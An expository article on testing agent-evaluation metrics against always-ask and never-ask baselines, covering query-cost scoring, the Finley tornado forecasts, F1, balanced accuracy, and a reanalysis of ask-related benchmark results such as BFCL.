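# Always-ask and never-ask policies as tests of metrics that charge for queries

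## What a query-cost metric measures, and why two trivial policies test it

A query-cost metric scores an agent that can ask for help while making a series of decisions. At each decision, the agent can query an oracle, which returns the correct answer or the true reward for an action. In practice the oracle is a program, a simulated user or a person. The score is the total reward the agent earns from its decisions, minus a fixed amount for each query. This amount is the query price, c, measured in the same units as the reward. A high score is supposed to mean that the agent queried the oracle when the answer was worth at least c and decided alone otherwise.

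The query cost c represents a real expense. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, imagine a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluation of the outcome costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients the two treatments look almost the same, and at some point one more evaluation is not worth another £5,000. For agents built on language models, the scarce resource is usually a person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who supervises several agents at once, with separate penalties for the interruption a question causes and the time the answer takes. A metric with a single c combines these two penalties.

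Current benchmarks have the same structure. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, in which an agent draws up routes, schedules and staffing plans from incomplete records. A human or simulated operator holds the missing facts, and a solver grades the plan against the true problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking a human. On its database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and GPT 5.3 Codex asked 1.0, but nobody could tell from those counts alone which of the two asked well.

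Always-ask queries the oracle at every decision, and never-ask queries it at none. Both are constant policies, so neither needs any judgment about when to ask. An evaluator can calculate their scores by hand before running any model, which makes them an easy test of the metric. If either one outscores an agent that chooses its questions with some skill, the evaluator should know why.

### Reward counts whether or not the agent looks

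*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an early version of this setting, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical reward.) The concern was that human oversight takes time. A person might need hours to judge properly how well a robot had cleaned an office, which is too long to spend on every training example. The agent therefore sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. In the active version, the agent chooses which rewards to see and should keep both its requests and its total training time low. According to a footnote, much of the discussion comes from an informal essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors.

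"Economical" leaves performance and the number of requests as two separate quantities. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) combines them by having the agent maximise total reward minus total query cost. Schulze and Evans adopted this problem and wrote it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first five parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, with states S, actions A, a transition function P that determines the next state, a reward function R and a time horizon τ. The sixth is the query cost, c > 0. At the start the agent knows everything except P and R.

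At each step t the agent chooses an action a_t and sets a switch i_t. With i_t = 1 it sees the reward and pays c. With i_t = 0 it pays nothing and sees nothing. Its return is

Return(T) = Σ [ R(s_t, a_t) − i_t · c ], summed over t = 0, …, T.

The reward R(s_t, a_t) enters this sum at every step, whatever the value of i_t. An agent that does something bad on a step it did not query still loses the points, but it doesn't observe the loss. Because the sum counts this true reward, which is the one the designers care about, an agent can't avoid the penalty for a bad action by not querying.

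It also follows that a query never improves the step it reports on. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates this with an agent that can press a button to switch monitoring on, which lets it see its rewards for a charge. The best policy is to walk straight to the rewarding cell with monitoring off and collect a reward the agent never sees. An agent that already knows the environment gains nothing from a query, and any other agent gains only to the extent that the query improves its later choices. Work on monitored Markov decision processes has since widened the framework. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that active reinforcement learning is the case in which paying always reveals the reward, whereas in general some rewards may be visible only under certain conditions, or never.

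### When a constant policy is the right one

Schulze and Evans note that when c is large relative to the possible returns, the agent should never query and should rely on what it already believes about the rewards. When c is very small, it can run an ordinary learning algorithm and query every time. How large c must be to rule out querying depends on how long the agent has to use what it learns. In one instance of their two-armed bandit test problem, the agent chooses between two slot machines that pay off with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and each query costs 0.5. If the agent has only a few pulls, the ideal policy is to never query and pick at random. With twelve pulls, querying is already worthwhile.

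At intermediate query costs, the ideal policy for a bandit is to always ask for a while, then switch permanently to never asking. Krueger and colleagues show that if a query isn't worthwhile at one pull, it won't be worthwhile at the next, because the agent will have the same information and less time left to benefit from an answer.

In environments with more than one state, the agent must also decide where to ask. Schulze and Evans use two small examples in which the agent knows the layout but not the rewards, and only one state offers a choice. In Late Fork, the choice comes after a series of forced moves. The rewards on those moves cannot affect what the agent does, so it should query only at the fork. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and depends on every later reward, so the agent should query everywhere. If every task were an Early Fork, a careful agent and always-ask would behave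 identically as long as there was anything left to learn, and no scoring formula could give them different scores.

Standard algorithms also become constant policies unintentionally. Optimism, a common approach to exploration, treats unfamiliar actions as if they had high rewards. An optimistic agent plans as though it knew the rewards, so it never queries. A learner that estimates the value of each action from experience also ends up never querying, because querying an action is always worth less than taking the same action without querying. By contrast, a heuristic from Krueger and colleagues queried far too much when Schulze and Evans ran it without tuning. Scoring the two constant policies therefore means scoring two failures that real learners fall into.

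### One case in numbers

Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions and would get 20 of them wrong without help. The need rate, p, is the share of decisions that need help, here 0.2. Each error costs 10. A question costs 1 and always prevents the error. The agent can partly tell which decisions need help. It asks on 16 of the 20 that do and on 8 of the 80 that do not, so it asks 24 questions and makes 4 errors.

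| Policy | Questions | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-ask | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Never-ask | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Perfect asking | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Example agent | 24 | 4 | 24 + 40 = 64 |

The score ranks the policies sensibly here only because it counts errors on every decision. If it counted errors only on decisions where the agent asked, never-ask would have a cost of 0 and beat even perfect asking.

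Two rates describe how well an agent places its questions. The hit rate, H, is the share of decisions needing help on which it asks, for the example agent 16/20 = 0.8. The false-ask rate, F, is the share of the other decisions on which it asks, 8/80 = 0.1. With N decisions and a loss of L per error, the total cost is

N · [ c · (pH + (1 − p)F) + L · p(1 − H) ].

The first term is the cost of questions and the second is the cost of errors. Always-ask has H = F = 1, never-ask has H = F = 0, and perfect asking has H = 1 and F = 0. A random mixture, which asks with a fixed probability regardless of the situation, has H equal to F on average. A random mixture that asks 24% of the time spends 24 on questions, the same as the example agent, but it catches only 4.8 of the 20 errors on average, so its expected cost is 176. Because the two policies ask equally often, the difference of 112 in their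 expected costs comes entirely from when they ask.

In the same example, changing the query price c can make each trivial policy beat a more selective one. At c = 0.05, always-ask costs 5 for its hundred questions, while the example agent costs 41.2 because its four misses still cost 10 each. At c = 12, never-ask still costs 200, while perfect asking costs 240 because each question now costs more than the error it prevents. An evaluator would have no reason to fault the formula for either result.

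### The break-even rule

The agent does not know in advance which decisions need help. At best it has a probability q that it will go wrong on the one in front of it. Asking costs c for certain. Not asking costs L with probability q, an expected loss of qL. So it should ask when qL exceeds c, that is, when

q > c/L.

In the running case the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so an agent should ask if it thinks it has a 15% chance of error but not if it thinks the chance is 5%.

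This is a simple case of the value of information, a general principle from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. For each possible question, their method estimates the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer, then subtracts the utility of the best action now and c. The agent asks only if the result is positive. In the running case, acting now is worth −qL and acting after the answer is worth 0, so the question is worth qL and the agent follows the same rule as before, asking only if qL > c.

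The derivation assumes an oracle that is never wrong. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an expert that is right with a stated probability a. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so consulting the expert is worth a − c points on average, where c is the query cost. The model should therefore ask when its confidence in its own answer is below a − c, which is the same as when its chance of error q is above (1 − a) + c. If c is 0.1, the model should ask above a 10% chance of error when the expert is perfect, and above 30% when the expert is right 80% of the time.

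They then raised the cost of asking to 1.5 points. At that cost, even a correct expert answer leaves the model at −0.5 or lower, while a wrong answer of its own leaves it at 0, so never-ask is the best policy however likely the model or the expert is to be right. All seven open-weight models in the main experiment still asked, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials, and six of them asked more often than when there was no waiting cost. These are fairly small models running with their reasoning mode off, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger systems. But in a wider set of 46 models, 16 asked on more than half the questions at the same cost, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

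The rule also has limits that do not appear in the running case. It evaluates each question separately. In a bandit, as Krueger and colleagues note, one more observation usually does not change which arm looks best, so an agent that evaluates questions this way values them at close to zero and stops too early. Timing also matters. Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, since the answer may arrive while it works. A single threshold is enough in the running case because each answer settles its own decision and has no bearing on the rest.

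### What beating them takes

An agent that cannot tell one decision from another has only the overall error rate, 20 in 100, so its q is 0.2 every time. Under the break-even rule, it always asks at c = 1, where the threshold is 0.1, and never asks at c = 3, where the threshold is 0.3. The better constant policy is therefore the best an agent can do without information about the particular case, and any further saving must come from identifying which decisions need help. At c = 1, the example agent saves 36 compared with always-ask, and perfect asking would save 80.

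An evaluation can fail to measure that saving in two ways. The scoring formula may reward something else, such as caution or silence. Or the tasks may not distinguish good asking from constant asking. If all 100 decisions needed help, always-ask and perfect asking would both make 100 queries and score the same under any formula. You et al. guarded against this second problem in a separate arithmetic test, where the model received the accuracies and the costs and had only to choose the better action. They weighted the cases so that always answering and always consulting would each be right 50% of the time. The seven models chose correctly on 58.5% to 69.0% of cases, only 8.5 to 19 percentage points better than either constant policy.

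Tang and colleagues build this contrast into their tasks. For each hidden fact, a solver computes how much the safest plan can still lose if the agent does not know whether the fact holds. They pair facts for which this loss is positive with similarly worded facts about other objects that leave the best plan unchanged. For example, the best routes may change if vehicle 1 must be back early but not if vehicle 2 must. An agent that asks about everything uncovers both kinds. The four frontier models they tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not. These figures depend on the operator's replies as well as the agents' questions, so they are not quite hit rates and false-ask rates. They are still much closer to a random mixture than to the example agent's 80% and 10%.

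## Testing metrics that score the decision to ask

Many benchmarks treat the decision to ask as a classification problem and set no penalty per question. Their designers label each decision in advance as one where the agent should or should not ask, then compare the label with what the agent did. They can then use the usual scores for classifiers.

These scores all start from four counts. For the example agent, they are 16 needed questions, 4 missed ones, 8 needless ones and 72 decisions on which it rightly stays silent. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the label, here 88 in 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, which is the share of the agent's questions that were needed (16/24), and the hit rate, which classifier studies call recall (16/20). Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the hit rate (16/20) and the share of decisions needing no question on which the agent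 stays silent (72/80). Ask-F1, despite its similar name, counts questions rather than decisions.

| Policy | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Total cost at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-ask | 80% | 0 | 50% | 200 |
| Always-ask | 20% | 0.33 | 50% | 100 |
| Random mixture, asking 24% of the time | 66% | 0.22 | 50% | 176 |
| Example agent | 88% | 0.73 | 85% | 64 |
| Perfect asking | 100% | 1 | 100% | 20 |

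Never-ask asks no questions, so its precision is undefined, and its F1 is 0 by convention. The figures for the random mixture are expected values.

### Accuracy

If p is the need rate, never-ask has an accuracy of 1 − p because it matches the label whenever no help is needed, and always-ask has an accuracy of p because it matches whenever help is needed. A random mixture of the two falls in between. At a need rate of 0.2, the example agent's accuracy is only 8 points higher than never-ask's, although its penalty is less than a third as large.

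Accuracy counts a needless question and a missed question as equally bad. In the cost formula, a needless question loses c, while a missed question loses L − c, because the agent loses L but avoids the deduction for asking. The two losses are equal only when c = L/2. Accuracy therefore ranks policies as the cost formula would if c were 5 in the running case, and an agent tuned for accuracy asks only when the chance of error is above one half. Given a 40% chance of losing 10 points, it stays silent and accepts an expected loss of 4, when asking would have deducted only 1.

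Weather forecasters ran into this in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, who forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. His results from March to May of that year were these:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
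| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored himself by the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Gilbert traced the fallacy to the assumption that forecasting a tornado is as hard as forecasting none, when tornadoes are very rare.

Finley could even have raised his accuracy by randomly dropping about half of his tornado warnings, as Stephenson (2000) shows in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*. Hits fall from 28 to 14 and false alarms from 72 to 37, but accuracy rises to 97.4%. Only 28 of Finley's 100 warnings came true, so dropping one at random was more likely to remove a mistake than a hit. The example agent would not gain from randomly dropping questions, because it needed two thirds of them. But an agent whose questions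 are mostly precautionary would gain, even though asking them may be quite sensible when the query price is low.

### F1

Gilbert's first replacement left out the correct "no tornado" forecasts, which had made up most of the total. He divided the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which gives Finley 28/123, or 0.228, and gives 0 to a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

If v is Gilbert's ratio, F1 equals 2v/(1 + v), so the two always rank forecasters in the same order. Finley's F1 is 0.37. Murphy reports that Gilbert himself had a low opinion of the ratio because it depends on how common the event is. F1 has the same weakness, and the always-ask policy benefits from it.

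In terms of the hit rate H and the false-ask rate F, precision is pH / (pH + (1 − p)F) and recall is H. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2pH / (pH + (1 − p)F + p).

Always-ask has H = F = 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.33 at a need rate of 0.2, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.89 at 0.8. The example agent, if its H and F stay the same, scores 0.73, 0.84 and 0.88 at those need rates. At 0.8 it therefore ranks below always-ask, a policy that exercises no judgment. That ranking is right at c = 1, where over 100 decisions, 80 of which need help, always-ask has a total loss of 100 and the agent 226. But F1 includes neither the charge for a question nor the loss from an error, so it would give the same ranking at c = 9, where always-ask has a total loss of 900 and the agent 754.

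If asking is correct on a share p of tasks, a random mixture that asks at rate r has an expected F1 of 2pr/(p + r), which rises with r. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) derives this for classifiers that label a random fraction of cases as positive, and calls the best expected score among them the Dutch Draw baseline. For F1, the baseline comes from labeling every case positive, and for accuracy, from always picking the more common label. A follow-up, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), proves that no other method that ignores the input does better on average, provided the score does not depend on the order of the cases. The best expected F1 for an agent that doesn't read the task is therefore the F1 of always-ask.

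Some real classifiers score below this baseline. On a heart disease dataset in which 139 of 303 patients had the disease, predicting that every patient is ill gives an F1 of 0.63. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on it with default settings, and two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, scored lower.

### An F1 comparison, recalculated

The same check changes how to read a recent result on agents. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed details from half of the tasks in two existing benchmarks, a simulated web shop (WebShop) and a text-based household simulation (ALFWorld). For example, a shopping request might no longer specify a colour, and a household task might no longer name the object to move. The agent can ask for clarification at any step, and it counts as having asked if it does so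 at least once during the task.

Matsnev's method has the model state two numbers at each step: how confident it is in its next action, and how uncertain it is about the request, from 0 to 1. If the second number reaches 0.5, the agent must ask. The comparison is with two earlier prompting methods that use a single confidence number. ReAct+UE discards the number after each step, and Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM) keeps it in the agent's history. Averaging the published figures over the five language models in the study, and adding the two constant policies for an even split of tasks, gives this:

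| Method | WebShop F1 | WebShop accuracy | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct+UE | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| UAM | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Matsnev's method | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always-ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |
| Never-ask | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Matsnev's main result is an F1 on ALFWorld 73% higher than ReAct+UE's. An always-ask policy would score 70% higher than ReAct+UE. Only five of the 30 combinations of model, method and benchmark have an F1 above 0.67.

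Matsnev also tried uncertainty thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 for asking, and the lowest threshold gave the best average F1 on both benchmarks, 0.46 on WebShop and 0.71 on ALFWorld. A threshold of 0 would make the agent ask every time, since the stated uncertainty can't be negative. On WebShop, ignoring the uncertainty estimate and always asking would have raised the average F1 by about 0.2.

Accuracy is more informative than F1 here because, with an even split, both constant policies score 50%. On ALFWorld all 15 combinations are above 50%, and the average rises from 58% to 68% with the new method. That looks like a real gain in telling vague tasks from clear ones, which F1 alone could not have established. On WebShop 11 of the 15 are below 50%, some of them far below. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp with UAM has an accuracy of 16%. Its published precision and recall imply that it asked on 9 of the 50 tasks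 with missing details and on 43 of the 50 complete ones. Perhaps a longer request gives the agent more details to question, or perhaps the labels are wrong. Either way, an agent that made the opposite choice on every task would have scored 84%, so a small improvement in F1 on this benchmark is hard to interpret.

Matsnev planned 100 tasks per combination, but the published figures imply that some runs dropped out and that the share of vague tasks in the remainder varied between about 0.43 and 0.61. For instance, GPT-5.1's ALFWorld results with the new method are consistent with 70 runs, 31 of them on vague tasks. Always-ask would score 0.61 on those runs, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.64. Recalculating the always-ask score for each combination favours the method, with seven of the 30 combinations beating always-ask instead of five.

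### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy, ½(H + 1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, does not depend on the need rate. Always-ask gets ½(1 + 0) and never-ask gets ½(0 + 1), so both score 50% at any need rate. A policy that chooses between asking and not asking at random also scores 50% on average, because its expected H and F are equal. Forecasters call a score equitable when all of these policies have the same expected score.

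In November 1884 the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a score for Finley's tornado forecasts that gives 0 both to always forecasting a tornado and to never forecasting one. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made some of the predictions and a forecaster guessing at random made the rest. The score is the fraction the infallible forecaster would have to make to produce Finley's actual table of results. This fraction equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F. Stephenson gives these rates as 0.549 and 0.026 for Finley, so Peirce's index is 0.523.

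Balanced accuracy is the same index on a different scale, (1 + H − F)/2. The example agent, with an index of 0.7, performs like a policy that asks exactly when it should on 70% of decisions and asks at random with probability 1/3 on the other 30%.

Gilbert had also found a score that gives both constant policies 0. He subtracted the number of hits expected from a random forecaster, about 1.8 for Finley's 100 warnings, from the numerator and denominator of his ratio. This lowered Finley's score only slightly, to 0.216. Peirce's score also gives both constant policies 0, but it gives Finley 0.523. Giving the constant policies equal scores does not settle how much a false alarm should count against a hit.

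The need rate determines how balanced accuracy weighs missed questions against needless ones. Each missed question lowers the hit rate by 1/20, while each needless question lowers the other term by 1/80, so a miss counts four times as much. In the cost formula, the corresponding ratio is (L − c)/c, which is 4 when c = 2. In general, the two ratios match when c = pL, which is also when always-ask and never-ask have the same total cost. At any other value of c, balanced accuracy and total cost can rank agents differently.

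A more cautious agent might ask on all 20 decisions that need help and on 32 of the other 80. At c = 1 its cost is 52, lower than the example agent's 64. But it scores lower than the example agent on balanced accuracy (80% against 85%), accuracy (68% against 88%) and F1 (0.56 against 0.73). All three metrics rank the example agent higher despite its four costly errors. A metric that passes the test of the constant policies can still misrank agents in this way.

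### A leaderboard that skips the question

In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) applied balanced accuracy to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited benchmark with a less obvious flaw. BFCL tests how well language models use software tools. Its multi-turn part has 800 items, each a conversation with a scripted user in a simulated environment, such as a brokerage account or a file system. Each item has a reference trajectory, which lists the tool calls its author expects the model to make on each turn.

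Half of the items are meant to test whether the model asks. In one category of 200 items, the user leaves out a value the model needs, and in another, the benchmark withholds a function. Under the official task definition, the model should request what is missing on that turn and make no tool call. The reference trajectory for the turn is therefore empty, and the scoring program skips the turn because it has no reference calls to compare with the model's.

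The benchmark's maintainers enabled a check of this turn in a change merged on 31 October 2024 and removed it in another merged on 8 November. The stated reason for removing it was that the benchmark would now assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

In one item, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company. The script supplies the name, Apple, on the next turn whether or not the model asked, and a model that asks gets no credit. A model fails the whole item if it makes no call on a turn where the reference has one, so a model that asks for the name and then asks for confirmation before placing the order fails. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple and bought the shares immediately. It also failed, but only because it had nothing left to do on the next turn and so made no call. In a later experiment, gpt-5.4 guessed a ticker symbol that doesn't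 exist, the simulator rejected the order, and the model went on to pass.

An always-ask policy would fail at the first turn on which the reference makes a call. A never-ask policy loses nothing on the turn designed to catch it, and is penalized only if its guess disrupts a later turn. gpt-5.4 had tried to act without the missing information on 16.4% of the should-ask items it passed, and gemma-4-E4B-it had done so on 45.1% of those it passed.

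### Scoring the same request twice

Liu and Han noticed that the benchmark already contained the paired items needed for a fair test. Each should-ask item is a complete item with one piece of information removed from one turn, so the same request appears once with everything the model needs and once without. The model should act on the complete version and hold back on the other.

For each version, Liu and Han record whether the model attempted a call that would change the environment, such as placing an order or moving a file. A rejected order counts as acting, but looking something up does not. Their score, decision accuracy, averages how often the model acts when the information is present and how often it holds back when the information is missing. A model that always acts scores 100 on the first rate and 0 on the second, and a model that always asks scores the reverse, so both average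 50.

That result depends on which pairs are included. Of the 400 should-ask items, 365 survived checks for faulty answer keys and mismatched twins. For 134 of these, the reference only involves looking something up or logging in, even on the complete version. Neither version requires a change to the environment, so not acting is correct on both, and a policy that never acts would score 100 on these pairs. If Liu and Han had scored these 134 together with the 223 pairs they kept, never acting would have scored about 69 and always acting about 31. Balanced accuracy protects against constant policies only if each pair requires opposite decisions.

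The other 8 exclusions came from checking the remaining pairs by hand. In one, the supposedly incomplete request was identical to the complete one. On the 223 pairs left, seven models scored as follows:

| Model | Official score on the should-ask items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 (77.3–84.1) |
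| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 (75.1–81.8) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 (74.3–82.2) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 (73.5–81.1) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 (73.3–81.0) |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 (71.8–79.6) |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 (63.6–71.8) |

gpt-5.4 ranks sixth of seven models on the official score but first on decision accuracy, partly because of the rule about empty turns. In 84 cases across the seven models, a model correctly held back but lost the item on a later turn because it replied in words without making a call. gpt-5.4 accounts for 40 of these cases, and in most of them it repeated what it still needed or declined again.

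gpt-5.4's first place is uncertain. The intervals overlap, and gpt-5.4 came first in 77.8% of the resamples that Liu and Han drew. On 27 of the incomplete turns, the user also asks for something the model could do without the missing piece, such as setting the parking brake when only the door-locking function is gone. Without those turns, gpt-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Max tie at 82.1%. Each model also ran only once per item, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. Only the two gemma models received a default prompt telling them to point out missing parameters. It is more certain that all seven models score well above 50, and that the official score does not track how well they decide when to ask.

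F1 would also have hidden this. If holding back counts as asking, always-ask has an F1 of 0.67 on these pairs, and gemma-4-E4B-it, the weakest model, has 0.62. The model scores lower than a constant policy even though it holds back on 52% of the incomplete requests and only 16.6% of the complete ones.

Decision accuracy measures only whether the model acted. Silence, a refusal and a good question all count as holding back. Liu and Han had a language model read these replies, and it judged that 86.5% of them asked for the missing information or reported the missing function. (The judge, deepseek-v4-flash, was one of the seven models under test, but its verdicts do not affect the scores.) The measure also penalises some behaviour that a user might want. gpt-5.4 did not try to act on 37 of the complete turns, sometimes because it stated the price of a purchase and waited for approval.

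### One added instruction

If the official score measured the decision to ask, it should change only when that decision changed. Liu and Han tested this by adding a short instruction to gpt-5.4's input, telling the model to act immediately as long as it had enough information, and not to ask questions or refuse.

The official score rose by 13.5 points on the items with a missing value, 16.0 points on those with a missing function and 23.5 points on the matching complete items. On the pairs, the share of complete requests that gpt-5.4 acted on rose from 83.4% to 97.8%, while the share of incomplete requests on which it held back fell from 78.0% to 65.9%. These changes nearly cancel, so decision accuracy only moved from 80.7% to 81.8%. The interval for that change runs from −2.5 to +4.8 points, so there could still be a modest effect in either direction, but not one close to the rise in the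 official score.

The instruction lowered the hit rate and the false-ask rate by similar amounts, which moved the model towards never-ask. Most of the extra points came from other parts of the conversation. Liu and Han examined the 83 items that went from fail to pass and found that in about 55% of them, the original run had stopped making calls on a later turn, while the new run carried on. The instruction forbids questions, forbids refusals and urges the model to keep going, so the experiment can't show which of the three produced the gain.

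They gave gemma-4-31B-it the opposite instruction, to ask before changing anything if a value or function was missing or the request was unclear. It held back on 70.9% of incomplete requests, up from 59.2%, and still acted on 95.1% of complete ones. Its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points to 83.0%, higher than that of any model in the table without added instructions. Its official score stayed roughly level in one of the four categories and fell by 5 to 6.5 points in the other three, though one of those drops was just short of statistical significance. A developer who chose prompts by the official score would have kept the first instruction and discarded this one.

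## Testing metrics that combine reward and queries

In a long task, it can be hard to label in advance which decisions need help. Many evaluations use no such labels and instead combine the agent's reward and number of queries into a score. An evaluator can test these scores on the running case in the same way as before.

| Policy | Queries | Error loss | Loss prevented per query | Distance below the random line | Total cost at c = 1 |
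|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-ask | 0 | 200 | undefined | 0 | 200 |
| One sure question | 1 | 190 | 10 | 8 | 191 |
| Random mixture, asking 24% of the time | 24 | 152 | 2 | 0 | 176 |
| Always-ask | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Example agent | 24 | 40 | 6.7 | 112 | 64 |
| Cautious agent | 52 | 0 | 3.8 | 96 | 52 |
| Perfect asking | 20 | 0 | 10 | 160 | 20 |

Error loss is the loss from mistakes, excluding any charge for queries. The "one sure question" policy asks only once, on a decision it would otherwise certainly get wrong. The cautious agent from the previous section asks on all 20 decisions that need help and on 32 that do not.

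### Reward alone and queries alone

If the score counts only reward, no policy can score better than always-ask. Each answer either prevents an error or changes nothing, so always-ask has an error loss of 0. It ties with perfect asking, which makes a fifth as many queries, and both do better than the example agent.

Charging for queries can reverse a ranking based on reward. Krueger and colleagues ran several learning algorithms for 4,096 episodes in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end. One group of algorithms estimated how much the agent would gain from knowing the reward of each action, and queried in proportion. Another group simulated different numbers of queries and picked the number that did best. In the chain, the first group earned more reward but did worse after the charge for queries, because it made more of them. The second environment was a long path that forks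 only at the end, like Late Fork in the first section. There, the first group did better after the charge because it did not query the forced moves.

If the score counts only queries, the never-ask policy ranks first with 0, the policy that asks one sure question ranks second, and perfect asking ranks third. The query count often appears next to other results as a measure of efficiency, though few people would rank agents by it alone.

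### Loss prevented per query

Dividing queries by successes can give the best score to a policy that never asks, even if it often fails. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, with an oracle that could correct its actions. They measured queries per successful grasp, among other things. The arm that never asked scored 0.00, the best possible score, although it picked up the cube only 61% of the time. The other three arms always succeeded and scored between 0.63 and 1.33.

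Loss prevented per query gives never-ask no score, but like precision, it ignores the questions an agent should have asked and didn't. In the running case, each needed question prevents exactly 10 points of loss, so the metric equals precision multiplied by 10. Always-ask scores 2 and the example agent scores 6.7. Perfect asking scores 10, but so does a policy that asks one question that is sure to be needed and then makes 19 errors.

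The ratio can also penalize a question worth asking. Suppose the example agent could ask one more question with a 50% chance of preventing an error. At c = 1 it should ask, because the question would save 5 points on average. But 5 is below the agent's current average of 6.7, so asking would lower its expected score. An agent tuned to this ratio would ask only the questions it was most certain would help.

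### A fixed budget

Another option is to allow every agent the same number of queries and compare their error losses. With a budget of 24 queries, the example agent has an error loss of 40. Always-ask would ask on the first 24 decisions and then stop. If the decisions that need help are spread evenly, its expected error loss is 152, no better than the random mixture's.

However, the policy that asks until the budget runs out can do well if the decisions come in a favorable order. If all 20 decisions that need help are among the first 24, asking on the first 24 prevents every error and beats the example agent. If 16 of the 20 are, it ties with the agent. An evaluator can prevent this by shuffling the decisions when they are independent. Shuffling isn't possible in a single long task, and a user's request may well be least clear at the start. The policy should then be included as a baseline,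 because an agent could match it without any judgment about when to ask.

The budget also has to be small enough to limit how often a policy can ask. With a budget of 100, always-ask ties for first place, just as it does on reward alone. Muraleedharan and Anamika set a budget for their robot arm, but the arm that asked at every step used only 26.6% of it, so the budget didn't limit any of the policies. Even a tight budget doesn't reward a policy for leaving queries unused. Perfect asking has 4 of its 24 queries left over, and they add nothing to its score.

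### When asking early and then stopping is right

So far each answer has settled one decision. If the agent can learn from an answer, the best policy may be to ask at the start and then stop.

Suppose that the 20 errors in the running case are all the same mistake, and that one correction permanently fixes it. An agent that asks from the start will reach the first decision it would have got wrong after about five questions on average. The policy that asks on the first 24 decisions will almost certainly receive the correction and make no errors afterwards. Its total cost is then 24, compared with 176 when each answer helps only once. It still wastes most of its queries, but an evaluator would be wrong to treat it as worthless.

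In a bandit, the ideal policy always has this form (see the first section). Krueger and colleagues tested preset stopping times on a bandit with six arms, 10,000 pulls and a query cost of 2. They compared these with a rule that estimates how many more queries it would take to change which arm the agent rates best. The agent keeps querying as long as those queries would cost less than the expected loss from committing to the arm it currently rates best. This rule did slightly better on average, but its main advantage was working well over a wide range of settings. A stopping time chosen with hindsight was nearly as good, which makes it a demanding baseline.

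How often a good learner asks also depends on how long it runs. In the worst case, the unavoidable loss in this kind of bandit grows in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the number of pulls. This loss includes the query costs, so if an algorithm achieves it, its number of queries can grow no faster than n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that means about 100 queries in 1,000 pulls, or 10%, but 10,000 in a million, or 1%. The same agent would look much more sparing with queries in the longer test.

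Never-ask can also be hard to score because a learner that never asks has only its initial beliefs about the rewards to guide it. In the ten-state chain, an agent that never queried did remarkably well when each query cost 10. Krueger and colleagues think this was probably because the task was difficult and the agent began with optimistic beliefs about the rewards. They warn that their experiments are not a rigorous comparison, but the never-ask baseline should still start with the same beliefs as the agent under test.

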